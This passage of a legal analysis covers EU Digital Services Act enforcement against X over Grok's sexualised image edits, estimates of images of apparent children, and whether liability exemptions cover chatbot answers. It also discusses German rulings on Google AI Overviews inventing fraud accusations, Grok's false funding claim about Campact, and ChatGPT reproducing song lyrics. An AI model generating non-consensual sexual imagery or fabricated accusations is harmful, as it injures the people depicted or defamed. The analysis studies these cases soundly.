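PPC Land lists the provisions at issue as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). Article 42(2) covers the information companies must publish about their moderation staff, while the duty to send the Commission a risk assessment is in Article 42(4). The Commission's announcement mentions a risk report, not staffing, so it may have cited the wrong paragraph.

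On the same day, the Commission extended the investigation it had opened in December 2023 to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. The extension concerns how X selects posts for its users, not the text or images the chatbot generates.

The Commission does not have to show that any particular image was illegal, only that X failed to assess or reduce the risks properly.

The Commission can impose interim measures if X makes no "meaningful adjustments", according to PPC Land. It has not announced any. X had already restricted the feature before the proceedings began, which weakened the case for an urgent order.

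The Commission had announced no decision on Grok by early December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) treated the investigation as still open on 3 December and mentioned no preliminary findings.

### The estimate of 23,000 images

The most widely quoted figure about the Grok images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. Software identified 12,995 of them as sexualised. Researchers counted 101 sexualised images of children, using software to find them and then checking by eye whether the person was clearly under 18.

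That is 0.505% of the sample. Applying this rate to all 4.6 million images gives about 23,000. The group's exact figure is 23,338, presumably because it used an unrounded total. A random sample is a sound basis for this kind of estimate, but with a count of only 101, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The true figure could also be higher if the software missed some images before anyone looked at them.

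The group describes these as sexualised images that "appear to depict children". Its definition of "sexualised" covers sexual positions and sexual fluids, but also underwear, swimwear and similarly revealing clothing. Vergnolle presents the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which the research does not support. Some of the images may well have been illegal, but a realistic picture of a child in a swimsuit is not automatically child sexual abuse material under EU law. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing such material, so they could not have counted it reliably.

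They did not examine the prompts or the original photographs either. The estimate therefore does not show how many people had consented, or how many pictures were sexualised before Grok altered them. It also covers X as a whole, with no separate figure for the EU.

Other counts support the general picture. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million posts, or 41% of those it reviewed, contained sexualised images of women. The center's total for men, women and children was about three million, over a slightly longer period. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of more than 20,000 images showed people who looked 18 or younger. This rate is not comparable with the center's rate for children, which was a quarter as high, because AI Forensics included people who looked exactly 18, used Google's Gemini model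 to judge age, and did not limit the 2% to sexualised images.

X was also slow to remove images it had already published. According to Holyrood, 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January, a day after X announced tighter restrictions on new edits. This may be better evidence for the Commission than the headline estimate, because it concerns specific posts that X could have found and deleted.

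### Whether X had to assess Grok

Vergnolle examined X's three published yearly risk reports for a forthcoming study and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. She argues, based on company law and the technical links between X and Grok, that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system", and that X would have had to assess it in either case. She notes that Grok comes in three variants, and worries that a company could escape scrutiny by deciding for itself which services its reports cover.

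X submitted its first report in September 2023, two months before xAI launched Grok, so only the two later reports could have covered Grok.

For those years, her argument is strong for Grok inside X. A user could tag the bot under a photograph and receive an altered version in the same public thread, which is hard to see as separate from the platform. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) describes Grok as a tool developed by "the provider of X", which fits the Commission's view that X and xAI belong to one economic unit. But common ownership is not enough by itself, because the DSA applies to each service separately. The argument is harder to make for Grok's separate app and website, which would matter to X's risk assessment mainly if people used them to make images that they then posted on X.

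Vergnolle also criticises how X assessed the risks it did include. X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting access to the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. That conclusion might have been defensible when the main danger was users uploading known images, which software can recognise, but it is much less convincing for a tool that creates new ones.

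X's public response has focused on its users. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said that people who prompt Grok for illegal material face the same penalties as people who upload it. X also said that it removes illegal material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. These measures are relevant to Article 35 because punishing offenders can reduce a risk. But they do not answer Vergnolle's main point, because Article 34 requires X to examine how its own design contributes to the harm, including its decision to offer a button that lets anyone undress a stranger in a photograph.

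Musk has denied being aware that Grok produced "any naked underage images" (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). His denial does not contradict the center's estimate, because the center's definition does not require nudity. His personal knowledge is also not decisive under the DSA, because the Commission can fine a company for negligence.

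### Slow enforcement and American pressure

In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that the Commission needs to do more against sexual images made without consent, a problem on X that goes well beyond Grok. He adds that X blocked the group's research on the subject. The fine of December 2025 did not concern Grok, but one of its three parts punished X for obstructing researchers. The Commission said this obstruction had made X's wider risks harder to supervise.

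The Commission's cases have been slow. If the Grok case takes as long as the first X case did, the Commission will reach a decision in about January 2028. Its investigation of Meta took more than two and a half years just to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements. At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in late summer 2028. By then, the version of Grok that caused the trouble may be several versions out of date.

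Some of the delay protects the company's rights. In the first case, X disputed its access to the investigation file and accused the Commission of keeping an incomplete file. The Commission had to answer these complaints in a decision of more than 180 pages. A careless decision would also be easier for a court to annul.

Even so, some parts of the Grok case should take less time than others. Judging whether X's safeguards were adequate requires technical evidence and probably expert advice. But the Commission should be able to tell from its own records whether X sent it a risk assessment before introducing Grok's image functions, so it could decide that point first. It did something similar in the investigation it opened in December 2023, ruling on checkmarks, advertisements and data access and leaving the rest for later. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*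 (Pingen, 2026), the part about illegal content and information manipulation was still open in January 2026.

American pressure is a second possible reason for the delay. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on "all American tech platforms and the American people". PPC Land reports that the Trump administration also barred five Europeans from entering the United States. Klasfeld (2026) writes in *Saturday Rewind* that Rubio sanctioned Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, over earlier research on hate speech on X. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the fine before the General Court.

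The Commission denies that any of this affects its work. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). He also expected no damage to trade talks with Washington.

The Commission's recent cases partly support this. It issued preliminary findings against Meta, another large American company, more than two months after the Justice Department intervened. But pressure could delay a case or reduce a fine without stopping enforcement, and the public record might not show it. About 11 of the 17 months between the preliminary findings against X and the fine fell after Donald Trump returned to office. That is consistent with both political caution and the time needed to deal with X's objections, and nothing published so far settles which mattered more.

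X's court challenge could affect the Grok case more directly. Brett Shumate of the Justice Department accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". If the General Court agreed and limited the "provider of X" to the Irish subsidiary, the Commission could still investigate how X used Grok, but it would have to calculate the maximum fine from a much smaller turnover. It might also no longer be able to hold xAI's parent company or Musk liable for the fine.

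## Whether the liability exemption covers generated answers

If a chatbot falsely claims that a surgeon lost her licence for fraud, a DSA fine would not compensate her. She would have to sue for damages under national law, and the company behind the chatbot may argue that the DSA's liability exemption protects it. The exemption often protects a social network when a user posts a false accusation, but it probably does not protect a company whose own model wrote the accusation. However, none of the Court of Justice's leading cases on the exemption involved a language model.

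### What the exemption does

The exemption only blocks liability that another law would impose, such as a duty under defamation law to pay damages. If it applies, the surgeon gets no damages, however serious the falsehood; otherwise, she must still prove everything that defamation law requires. Under recital 17, the exemption covers every type of liability, so it can also defeat a criminal charge.

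The European Parliament and Council set different conditions for each kind of intermediary.

| Service | Main conditions | Difficulty with a generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit (Article 4) | The company does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information | The model composes the information |
| Caching (Article 5) | The company keeps temporary copies only to speed up or secure delivery, and does not modify them | Even a summary changes the wording |
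| Hosting (Article 6) | A user provided the information, and the company does not know it is illegal or acts quickly after finding out | The user usually provided only the prompt |

The hosting exemption is the most promising for a chatbot company because it does not expressly forbid changes to the information. To defeat the exemption, a prosecutor has to show that the company actually knew of the illegal content. In a claim for damages, it is enough that the company knew of facts that made the illegality apparent, for example from a clear and well-documented report. To keep the exemption, the company must then remove the content or block access "expeditiously", but the DSA sets no deadline in hours or days.

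Article 7 protects companies that voluntarily look for illegal content, and under recital 26 courts should ignore such efforts when they assess whether a company is neutral. OpenAI's filters therefore do not count against its neutrality. It is less clear whether Article 7 protects safety training, because the article covers measures for detecting and removing illegal content, while training changes what the model writes.

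Under Article 6(4), a court can order a company to end or prevent an infringement even if the exemption applies. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a court could order Facebook to remove an insult to the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek and also posts with an equivalent message, provided that Facebook did not have to assess each one independently. A similar order could help the surgeon with reworded versions of the accusation. National law may require her to report the answer before she sues. In *YouTube* (2021), the CJEU accepted a German rule that allows such orders against a host only if the host failed to act after a report.

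### The active-role test

The Court of Justice developed its main test for the exemption in a dispute about advertising. Trade mark owners, including Louis Vuitton, objected to Google letting advertisers buy brand names as keywords. Some of the resulting links led to sites that sold imitation goods (CJEU, *Google adwords*, 2010).

The Court held that Google could use the hosting exemption only if its role was neutral. CMS Law-Now's *Trade mark infringement and intermediary liability* (2010) quotes the test, under which the company's conduct must be "merely technical, automatic and passive", indicating that it neither knows nor controls the data it stores. According to SCL's *Google AdWords*, charging for the service and setting the payment terms were not enough to deprive Google of the exemption. But the Court did consider it relevant whether Google had helped draft the advertisements. This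 is the most difficult part of the judgment for a chatbot company, because its model drafts the whole text.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court applied the test to an online marketplace. eBay could store sellers' offers, set the terms of its service and take a fee without losing the exemption. It took an active role if it promoted particular offers or improved how they were presented.

In *Papasavvas* (2014), a newspaper publisher tried to use the exemption for its own website. The Court refused because the publisher knew what it had posted and controlled it.

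The 2021 judgment joined two copyright cases, one against YouTube and one against Cyando, a file-sharing service operator. The CJEU noted that neither company created, selected or viewed the files that users uploaded. It held that a platform does not acquire knowledge of specific illegal files merely because it indexes uploads automatically, offers a search function or recommends videos. Using software to detect copyright infringements does not make the platform active either. But a company loses the exemption if it helps give the public illegal copies in some way beyond providing the platform.

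Recital 18 of the DSA adopts this test. It also excludes from the exemption any information that comes from the provider itself, "including" information developed under its editorial responsibility. The word "including" makes editorial responsibility an example rather than a requirement, so an operator cannot rely on the exemption just because no editor read the answer.

### The argument against an exemption

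The case against exempting the chatbot's false claim has four steps:

1. Article 6 protects the storage of information that a user provided.
2. The patient asked a question about the surgeon, and the accusation was not in it.
3. The model added the accusation. Since the model is part of the operator's service and no outside person supplied the claim, the information came from the operator.
4. Under recital 18, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the operator.

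Attributing generated answers to the operator is the step most open to dispute, because nobody at the company chose the words and a model is not an employee. But companies routinely provide information through automatic systems. If a weather service publishes a computer-generated forecast, the forecast comes from the weather service even if no meteorologist has looked at it.

On Verfassungsblog, Bassini and Palumbo also distinguish the user's prompt from the generated output, and they ask whether generation is "a genuinely creative activity". A court would not have to answer that, because the test in Recital 18 is who provided the information, and a false accusation can come from the operator whether or not it is creative. If a bank rents its model from a developer, the two companies may dispute which of them provided the words, but the customer did not provide them.

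Opponents of the exemption can add that the operator plays an active role, since it chooses the model, writes the system instructions and adjusts the filters. This argument is less certain, because YouTube also designs the software that recommends videos, and the Court did not treat general control over a system as knowledge of each video. The argument from the source of the information does not depend on the operator's role. The active-role test determines whether a company did too much with material that someone else supplied, and no one else supplied the accusation against the surgeon.

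### Three replies

Article 6 refers separately to information "provided by" a user and information stored "at the request of" a user. This suggests that the patient did not provide the answer merely by asking the question that led to it. If asking for something were the same as providing it, the words "provided by" would add nothing.

One argument for applying the exemption is that a generated answer summarises other people's pages. This has some force because search engines have long displayed extracts from websites. Article 3(b) also defines users broadly enough to include people who use a service to make information accessible, which arguably covers a blogger who lets search engines index their blog.

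It is harder to say that the blogger provided ChatGPT's summary. Recital 21 allows conduits and caches to make technical changes to information only if the changes preserve its integrity. Converting a file to another format meets that condition, but combining ten pages into a paragraph that drops their qualifications and draws a conclusion does not. The recital does not apply to hosting, although a court could use the same idea to decide whether the information still comes from the original author.

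**The operator cannot know each answer in advance.** ChatGPT generates too many answers for OpenAI to read, and the Court's test does refer to "automatic" conduct. OpenAI could also cite a French ruling on Google's keyword suggestions. According to IPKat (2014), the court held that suggestions drawn automatically from earlier users' most frequent queries did not give Google an active role.

In that case, though, the advertiser chose the keyword and edited the advertisement, while a chatbot's user does neither. More importantly, lack of knowledge is an additional condition for a company that stores users' information, and it does not turn the company's own information into a user's.

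Unpredictability can still help the operator if national law makes liability depend on fault, because the operator can argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the accusation. If the exemption applied, it would end the claim for damages before a court considered fault.

### Four answers about the surgeon

A chatbot could qualify for the exemption for some answers but not others, because the source of the words varies.

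Suppose the chatbot finds a blog that accuses the surgeon, and quotes one sentence from it with a link. Among answers based on web pages, this gives the operator its strongest claim to the exemption, because the blogger wrote every quoted word. A court could still reasonably decide either way, because the blogger may never have used ChatGPT and a sentence taken out of context can mean something different.

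Now suppose the chatbot accurately summarises the blog, telling the patient in its own words that the surgeon lost her licence for fraud. The exemption probably does not apply, because although the false claim came from the blogger, the operator's model selected it, rephrased it and perhaps presented it as fact. A Munich court has refused the exemption for AI-generated output. Adding "according to a blog" would bring the answer closer to a quotation, but no provision of the DSA makes attribution decisive.

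The easiest case is an accusation that the model invents. Suppose a patient asks only whether a surgeon is experienced, and the answer includes a made-up accusation against the surgeon. Neither the patient nor a website provided the accusation, so the exemption should not apply.

When a user deliberately provokes an illegal answer, whether the exemption applies depends on what the user contributed. If a former patient dictates an accusation and tells the chatbot to repeat it, the operator can plausibly argue that it is storing information the user provided. If he only asks for "something damaging" and the model makes up a fraud conviction, the model supplied the illegal part, even though his bad intentions may make him liable as well.

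Some services would lose the exemption even for material that users supply. Recital 20 excludes a company that deliberately works with a user to carry out illegal activities, for example by offering a service mainly for that purpose. An app that advertises that it can undress women in photographs without their consent could lose the exemption on this ground, even though the user supplies the photograph.

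X might argue instead that the @grok account is a user of X and that X merely hosts its public posts. Article 6(2) makes this difficult because the exemption does not apply if the user acts under the provider's "authority or control", and the Commission already treats X and Grok's developer as parts of one economic unit.

### Why designation as a search engine is not enough

ChatGPT's designation does not settle whether OpenAI is liable for a particular sentence in an answer. Articles 4 to 6 do not mention search engines, so to be exempt, OpenAI would still have to meet the conditions for a conduit, cache or host.

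OpenAI could argue that the designation at least confirms that ChatGPT is an intermediary service. But that status need not extend to everything the model writes.

The case law on Google does not settle the question. *Google France* concerned advertisements that customers had written and asked Google to store, not ordinary search results. Recital 29 accordingly lists "paid referencing services" as an example of hosting, while search engines appear only in the more cautiously worded list in recital 28.

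Designation as an online platform would not have exempted OpenAI from liability for ChatGPT's answers either, since platforms are exempt only for information their users provide. In The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, João Pedro Quintais of the University of Amsterdam describes ChatGPT as a mixture of a search engine, an online platform and something closer to a publisher of its own content. The publisher-like function is the relevant one when ChatGPT invents an accusation.

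### Data protection claims and the Russmedia judgment

Even an operator that qualified for the exemption could not use it against every claim. In December 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case about Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian online marketplace for classified advertisements. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely said a woman offered sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

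The Romanian courts disagreed about the exemption. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the first court awarded the woman €7,000, but a second court found for Russmedia because it was only a host. A third court then asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

The Court focused on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It held that Russmedia was a "controller", meaning a company that helps decide why and how someone's data are used. Russmedia published the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass on their content. As a controller, it had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, check whether the advertiser was the person described, and refuse to publish them if there was neither explicit consent nor another legal ground.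 It also had to take security measures against copying.

Russmedia could not avoid these duties by relying on the hosting exemption or the ban on general monitoring. The Court was interpreting the E-Commerce Directive, but Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the same rules are now in Articles 4 to 6 and 8 of the DSA. Article 2(4) also leaves data protection law unaffected, so there is little reason to expect a different result under the DSA.

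Lawyers disagree about how broadly the judgment applies. LexBlog warns against overstating its reach, because the case involved sensitive data and an operator that the Court considered a controller. Those facts are a good reason not to require every host to screen every upload. They are a weaker reason to limit the ruling on the exemption, because the Court reasoned more generally that the exemption cannot interfere with the GDPR.

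Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* criticises the ruling's consequences for free expression. A person who objects to a false post can present the complaint as a data protection claim instead of a defamation claim, then argue that the host has no immunity, must filter uploads, and should not tell the author about the removal or offer an appeal. This is a serious problem for social networks, where removal restricts another person's speech. The objection is weaker when a model invented the accusation, because there is no author to notify, although excessive filtering could still deprive users of accurate information.

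The surgeon can use part of the judgment, because the Court confirmed that controllers must be able to show that personal data are accurate. The checks that the Court required for sensitive data do not directly apply, because her complaint concerns fraud rather than her health or sex life, though the GDPR separately protects data on criminal offences. A private answer also differs from an advertisement on the open internet. If the chatbot's operator is a controller of the data in its answers, which seems likely because it decides how the service uses those data, the exemption would not defeat her data protection claim. The exemption could still matter for her defamation claim, because the Court left it available outside data protection.

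### An exemption in return for duties

Bassini and Palumbo propose giving AI companies the exemption in exchange for DSA duties. They concede that it is disputable whether generated output counts as third-party material, and their arguments are mainly practical. They find it paradoxical that these duties apply to Grok through X but not to a standalone chatbot that poses similar dangers. They also want to spare companies strict liability (liability without fault) for text generated by a "black box", and they think a milder regime would help Europe compete.

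The proposal could benefit users too. A company that risks a lawsuit over every false sentence may stop its chatbot from discussing named people at all. With an exemption, the company could let the chatbot answer questions about surgeons and ministers, and correct reported errors.

Refusing a company the exemption does not automatically make it strictly liable, because national law can require fault. The proposal therefore protects companies from a risk of strict liability that may not exist in every member state.

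Extending the exemption to generated answers would also leave victims of generated falsehoods worse off than victims of ordinary posts. If a user defames the surgeon on a social network, the network may be exempt, but she can sue the user. If a model generates the false accusation, there may be nobody else to sue, and she would bear the whole loss until she found the answer and reported it.

A report might not help her for long. Under the case law, a host loses the exemption when it knows about specific illegal information. The operator could delete the reported answer and claim the exemption again when the model generated the same accusation for another patient in different words.

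OpenAI will have the DSA's risk duties by January 2027 whether or not it gets the exemption, so the EU would secure no new duties from the company in exchange for granting it. Small operators would get the exemption without the top tier's duties, unless legislators extended those duties to companies that might not be able to afford them.

Other scholars would change the law more openly. Ershad Tavanadoost argues that reinterpreting the old categories is not enough and proposes a new one, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries", for services that both find and generate information. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, suggests adjusting liability shields to give AI companies a reason to reduce harmful content. He discusses Section 230, the US rule that protects online services from liability for users' posts, but the idea could also work in the EU.

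Bassini and Palumbo's exchange would be fairer if a report ended the exemption for the false claim itself, not only for one saved copy. Once the surgeon showed that she still held her licence, the operator could be liable if its chatbot kept generating the claim that she had lost it. The company would have time to correct an error it could not have foreseen and a financial reason to keep it from recurring. The European Parliament and the Council would have to add this rule to the DSA, because Article 6 now covers only information that a user provided.

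## What courts have ruled on false and infringing answers

Between September 2025 and June 2026, German regional courts ruled in four cases about text that a language model had written. Two claimants complained about false statements, one about copied song lyrics and one about trade marks. Only the trade mark claim failed completely.

Three of the four rulings are interim. A German court can grant an interim injunction before a full trial if the matter is urgent and the claimant shows that the facts are credible, for example with a sworn statement. Appeals in these cases end at the higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, can therefore settle the disagreements described below only if someone brings an ordinary lawsuit.

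### Google's overview of a Munich publisher

In January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. Above the results, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that a model writes from web pages. It began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to this overview and another six days later, the publisher lured customers into "subscription traps", demanded money from people who had already paid, and often changed its name. One overview also named a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines about technology and history.

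The first source listed was a law firm's article warning about other businesses, and it mentioned neither publisher. The model had apparently merged several companies into one story.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 and 26 January | Two searches produce the disputed overviews |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers send a warning letter; Google replies that it cannot process complaints at that email address and points to an online form, which the lawyers then use |
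| 10 February | Another search produces a text with much the same content |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| 23 April | The court hears the case |
| 28 May | The court grants most of the injunction |

Google's main defence was that a search engine only displays other people's information automatically. It would then be liable only if it ignored a report of an obvious violation, and Google considered the publishers' complaints too thin for that. It also argued that:

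- customer reviews supported some of the accusations;
- the links showed users that the summary relied on other websites;
- the disputed text no longer appeared, so there was no risk of repetition;
- any ban should apply only in Germany.

### Why the court called the text Google's own

Under German law, someone who directly causes an unlawful interference must stop even if they are not at fault, while someone who only contributes to it has more limited duties. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as contributors for the pages they list.

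The Munich court, LG München I (2026), put Google in the first group for its overviews. The text had its own wording and structure, answering the question, listing typical features of the supposed scam and advising users what to do. Only Google could influence the model and its algorithms. Above all, some of the accusations appeared on none of the linked pages.

The court also explained why the lenient rule for search results did not fit Google's summaries. A search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and cannot easily check their claims, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages it draws on. People also need search engines to find anything on the internet, but they can manage without the summaries.

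The links did not relieve Google of responsibility either. German courts hold newspapers responsible for a front-page statement that is complete in itself, even if readers would learn more from the article inside. The Munich court applied the same idea to the overview and added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

Finally, the publishers could not have sued the linked websites over claims those websites never made, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, there might be nobody who had to correct a falsehood that takes some work to detect.

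Google's influence over its algorithms is the weakest of these reasons, because Google also designs the ranking of ordinary search results. The invented claims are a much better reason, but the court did not limit its ruling to them. Although some accusations may have come from customer reviews, the court still held Google responsible because the model had turned them into new statements. Google then had to show that these statements were true, which it could not do with anonymous reviews.

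#### The DSA and what the court left open

The court dealt briefly with the DSA's hosting exemption, holding that Google could not use it because Google was doing more than hosting. It also held that Google could not rely on a notice-and-takedown rule for search engines. It did not analyse in detail who had "provided" the text within the meaning of Article 6.

The refusal would matter more in a lawsuit for damages. The publishers sought only an order for Google to stop, and the court pointed out that Article 6(4) allows such orders even against hosts.

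The court did not decide whether an operator has to check an overview before anyone complains. It said this duty might begin only with a complaint, but the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It rejected Google's attempt to limit the duty to obvious violations. Under the Munich ruling, an operator that corrects an error promptly after the first report can therefore still argue that it is not liable.

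The court also classed some of the accusations, such as "dubious business practices", as opinions, which German law protects strongly. But it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the text came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. Google was thus responsible for these opinions as an author would be, but with less protection than a human author.

The publishers won only part of their case. The court refused to ban the claim that they worked with a debt collection company, because it was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban an accusation that the overviews did not contain, although readers might have inferred it.

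The injunction extends beyond Germany because the court relied on EU rules under which member states recognise each other's judgments. According to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), Google said in June that it would appeal. No appeal ruling had become public by early December.

### Grok's claim about Campact

A Hamburg court had reached a similar result eight months earlier and gave much less reasoning. On 6 August 2025 the @grok account answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The account stated that Campact, a campaign group on the list, got a high share of its money from the federal government, and cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

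LG Hamburg (2025) banned the claim on 23 September without a hearing. The defendant was xAI, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was true. The company had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on this point.

The court saw no reason to treat the post differently because a machine had written it. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users were likely to give them particular weight. By presenting the claim on its account, xAI had at least adopted it as its own, so the court did not need to decide whether the words had been xAI's from the start.

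The ruling is a weak precedent for the DSA because the court did not mention the liability exemption and heard no real defence. Campact also brought its case against the company that operated the account, so the court did not have to consider whether X could claim to be merely the host of @grok's posts. The published order lists its legal status as "unknown". German law sets no fixed deadline for objecting to an interim injunction issued without a hearing, so xAI may still be able to challenge the order.

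The court's view of readers is the most useful part of the ruling for the surgeon. Operators often warn that chatbots make mistakes, but a general warning is unlikely to help an operator much if the chatbot also presents itself as a reliable source of facts.

### Perfume imitations in Berlin

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) dismissed a perfume company's claim about the same Google feature. When users asked for "fragrance twins" of the company's brands, AI Overviews and AI Mode, in which users can ask follow-up questions, named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The company wanted an EU-wide ban on using its trade marks in this way.

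Trade mark law has a narrower test for liability than defamation law. The owner can act only against a company that itself "uses" the mark, meaning that the company controls the use and makes the mark part of its own commercial communication. In 2010, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google did not use brand names merely by letting advertisers book them as keywords. In a 2022 case about Louboutin shoes, it held that an online marketplace may itself be using a mark on other sellers' goods if customers could think the marketplace was selling them.

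The Berlin court found it far-fetched that anyone would connect Google with the perfumes in an overview, even though advertisements for imitations appeared above some of the overviews. A claim under unfair competition law also failed, because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete and Google received no payment for the links in the text.

Both results can be right. A newspaper that writes and publishes a list of perfume imitations is not using the trade marks to sell perfume, but it would still be liable if the list falsely accused a manufacturer of fraud.

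The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the Berlin court also made findings about who is responsible for the content:

| Question | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| How do users understand an overview? | As a complete answer they have little reason to check | As a new format for search results |
| Does Google present the text as its own? | Yes | No, and it does not have to distance itself from it |
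| Who determines the content? | Google, which offers the model and can influence its algorithms | Mainly the websites whose information fits the query |

The facts explain part of the difference. In Berlin, the overviews summarised websites that did compare the perfumes, and the perfume company could try to sue the sellers. In Munich, the model had added accusations that nobody had made.

The two courts' reasoning could lead to different results if Google's model accurately summarised a defamatory blog. Google would probably be directly liable under the Munich court's reasoning, because its model had written a new text. Under the Berlin court's reasoning, Google could argue that it had only presented the blogger's claim in another format, although that ruling concerned trade mark use and would not bind a court hearing a defamation case.

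The Munich view of authorship is more convincing. Users may well understand that an overview is based on other websites, but that does not mean those websites wrote it. The Berlin court also went further than necessary when it held that Google has no influence on which sources the answer uses. The perfume company had not shown that Google favoured its own advertisers, but Google still designs the system that finds and selects the pages. The court could have dismissed the claim simply because nobody would think Google was selling the perfumes.

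The perfume company made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a report about someone else's infringement, so the Berlin ruling does not settle what Google must do after such a report. It is a first-instance decision, and the perfume company could appeal it.

### Song lyrics and the user's prompt

The copyright case had a full trial, and it contains the most detailed discussion of whether the operator or the user is responsible for an answer. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics or chorus of a song were, it produced recognisable lyrics without searching the web.

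The model repeated the chorus of Rolf Zuckowski's children's song "Es schneit" almost exactly but made up the verses. The court still found an infringement because the chorus was recognisable despite the invented verses.

In its judgment of 11 November 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I found infringements at two stages. The models had "memorised" the lyrics, so they contained copies even though nobody could point to where a song was stored. ChatGPT then copied the lyrics again in its answers and made them available to the public.

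#### Who makes the copy

OpenAI argued that the user was responsible for the answers. German copyright law generally holds the person who controls the act of copying responsible. The court decided that OpenAI controlled it, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and the questions contained none of the lyrics. A user does not become the maker of a copy just by typing the prompt that triggers it.

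The court rejected a comparison with online radio recorders, where the user counts as the person making the recording. It also distinguished OpenAI from a hosting platform because OpenAI was responsible for what its models contained. Although the ruling concerned copyright, it supports the argument that a user who asks a question has not "provided" the answer under Article 6 of the DSA.

Control can pass to a user who "provokes" an infringing answer. The court did not define the term, but GEMA's tests fell short of it. The court treated the prompts as simple, even though some tests used custom bots whose instructions described the bot as an expert that could reproduce all song lyrics correctly and completely. OpenAI would have a better argument that the user provoked the answer if the user had pasted in half a song and asked for the rest, or had used a jailbreak to get past a filter.

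A court could draw the same line in a defamation case, between a neutral question about the surgeon and a demand for something damaging.

#### Private answers that count as public

A private chat is not public under the DSA, but copyright law applies a different test. The court held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public because anyone with internet access could retrieve them, whether or not anyone did.

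OpenAI objected that its answers vary at random, so the text a user receives need not match anything the company keeps available. The court considered this irrelevant because it was enough that users could retrieve the lyrics, and the answers had stayed close to the originals.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements and to disclose their extent and what OpenAI had earned from them. It also found OpenAI liable for damages in principle. GEMA lost a further claim about ChatGPT naming the songwriters as authors of altered lyrics.

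OpenAI's appeal was still pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich on 31 July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). GEMA had just won most of a second case in the lower court, against the music generator Suno, but that ruling was not final either.

#### The first case at the Court of Justice

A Hungarian case could soon affect how national courts treat copied text in chatbot answers. Like Company, which runs several news and information portals, sued Google over answers from its chatbot Gemini between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose press office describes the case as the first on generative AI to reach the Court (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

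Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, said in his opinion of 3 November 2026 that a chatbot can infringe press publishers' rights when it retrieves articles and reuses them in its answers. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, summarises the two ways this can happen: the answer lets readers skip the article, or the retrieval gets past a paywall. Anyone may still use the facts themselves.

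The opinion does not bind the Court, and the judgment may leave much of the GEMA dispute open. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics from what it had learned in training, whereas the Hungarian case mainly concerns articles that Gemini found on the web. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) considers the two questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. If the Court agrees, it will not have to decide whether a model can contain an illegal copy.

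### Banning a claim that changes its wording

A court can forbid a newspaper to repeat a particular sentence, but such a ban would achieve little against a chatbot, which may make the same accusation in different words each time. Yet any order must be precise enough for the chatbot's company to know what it may not do.

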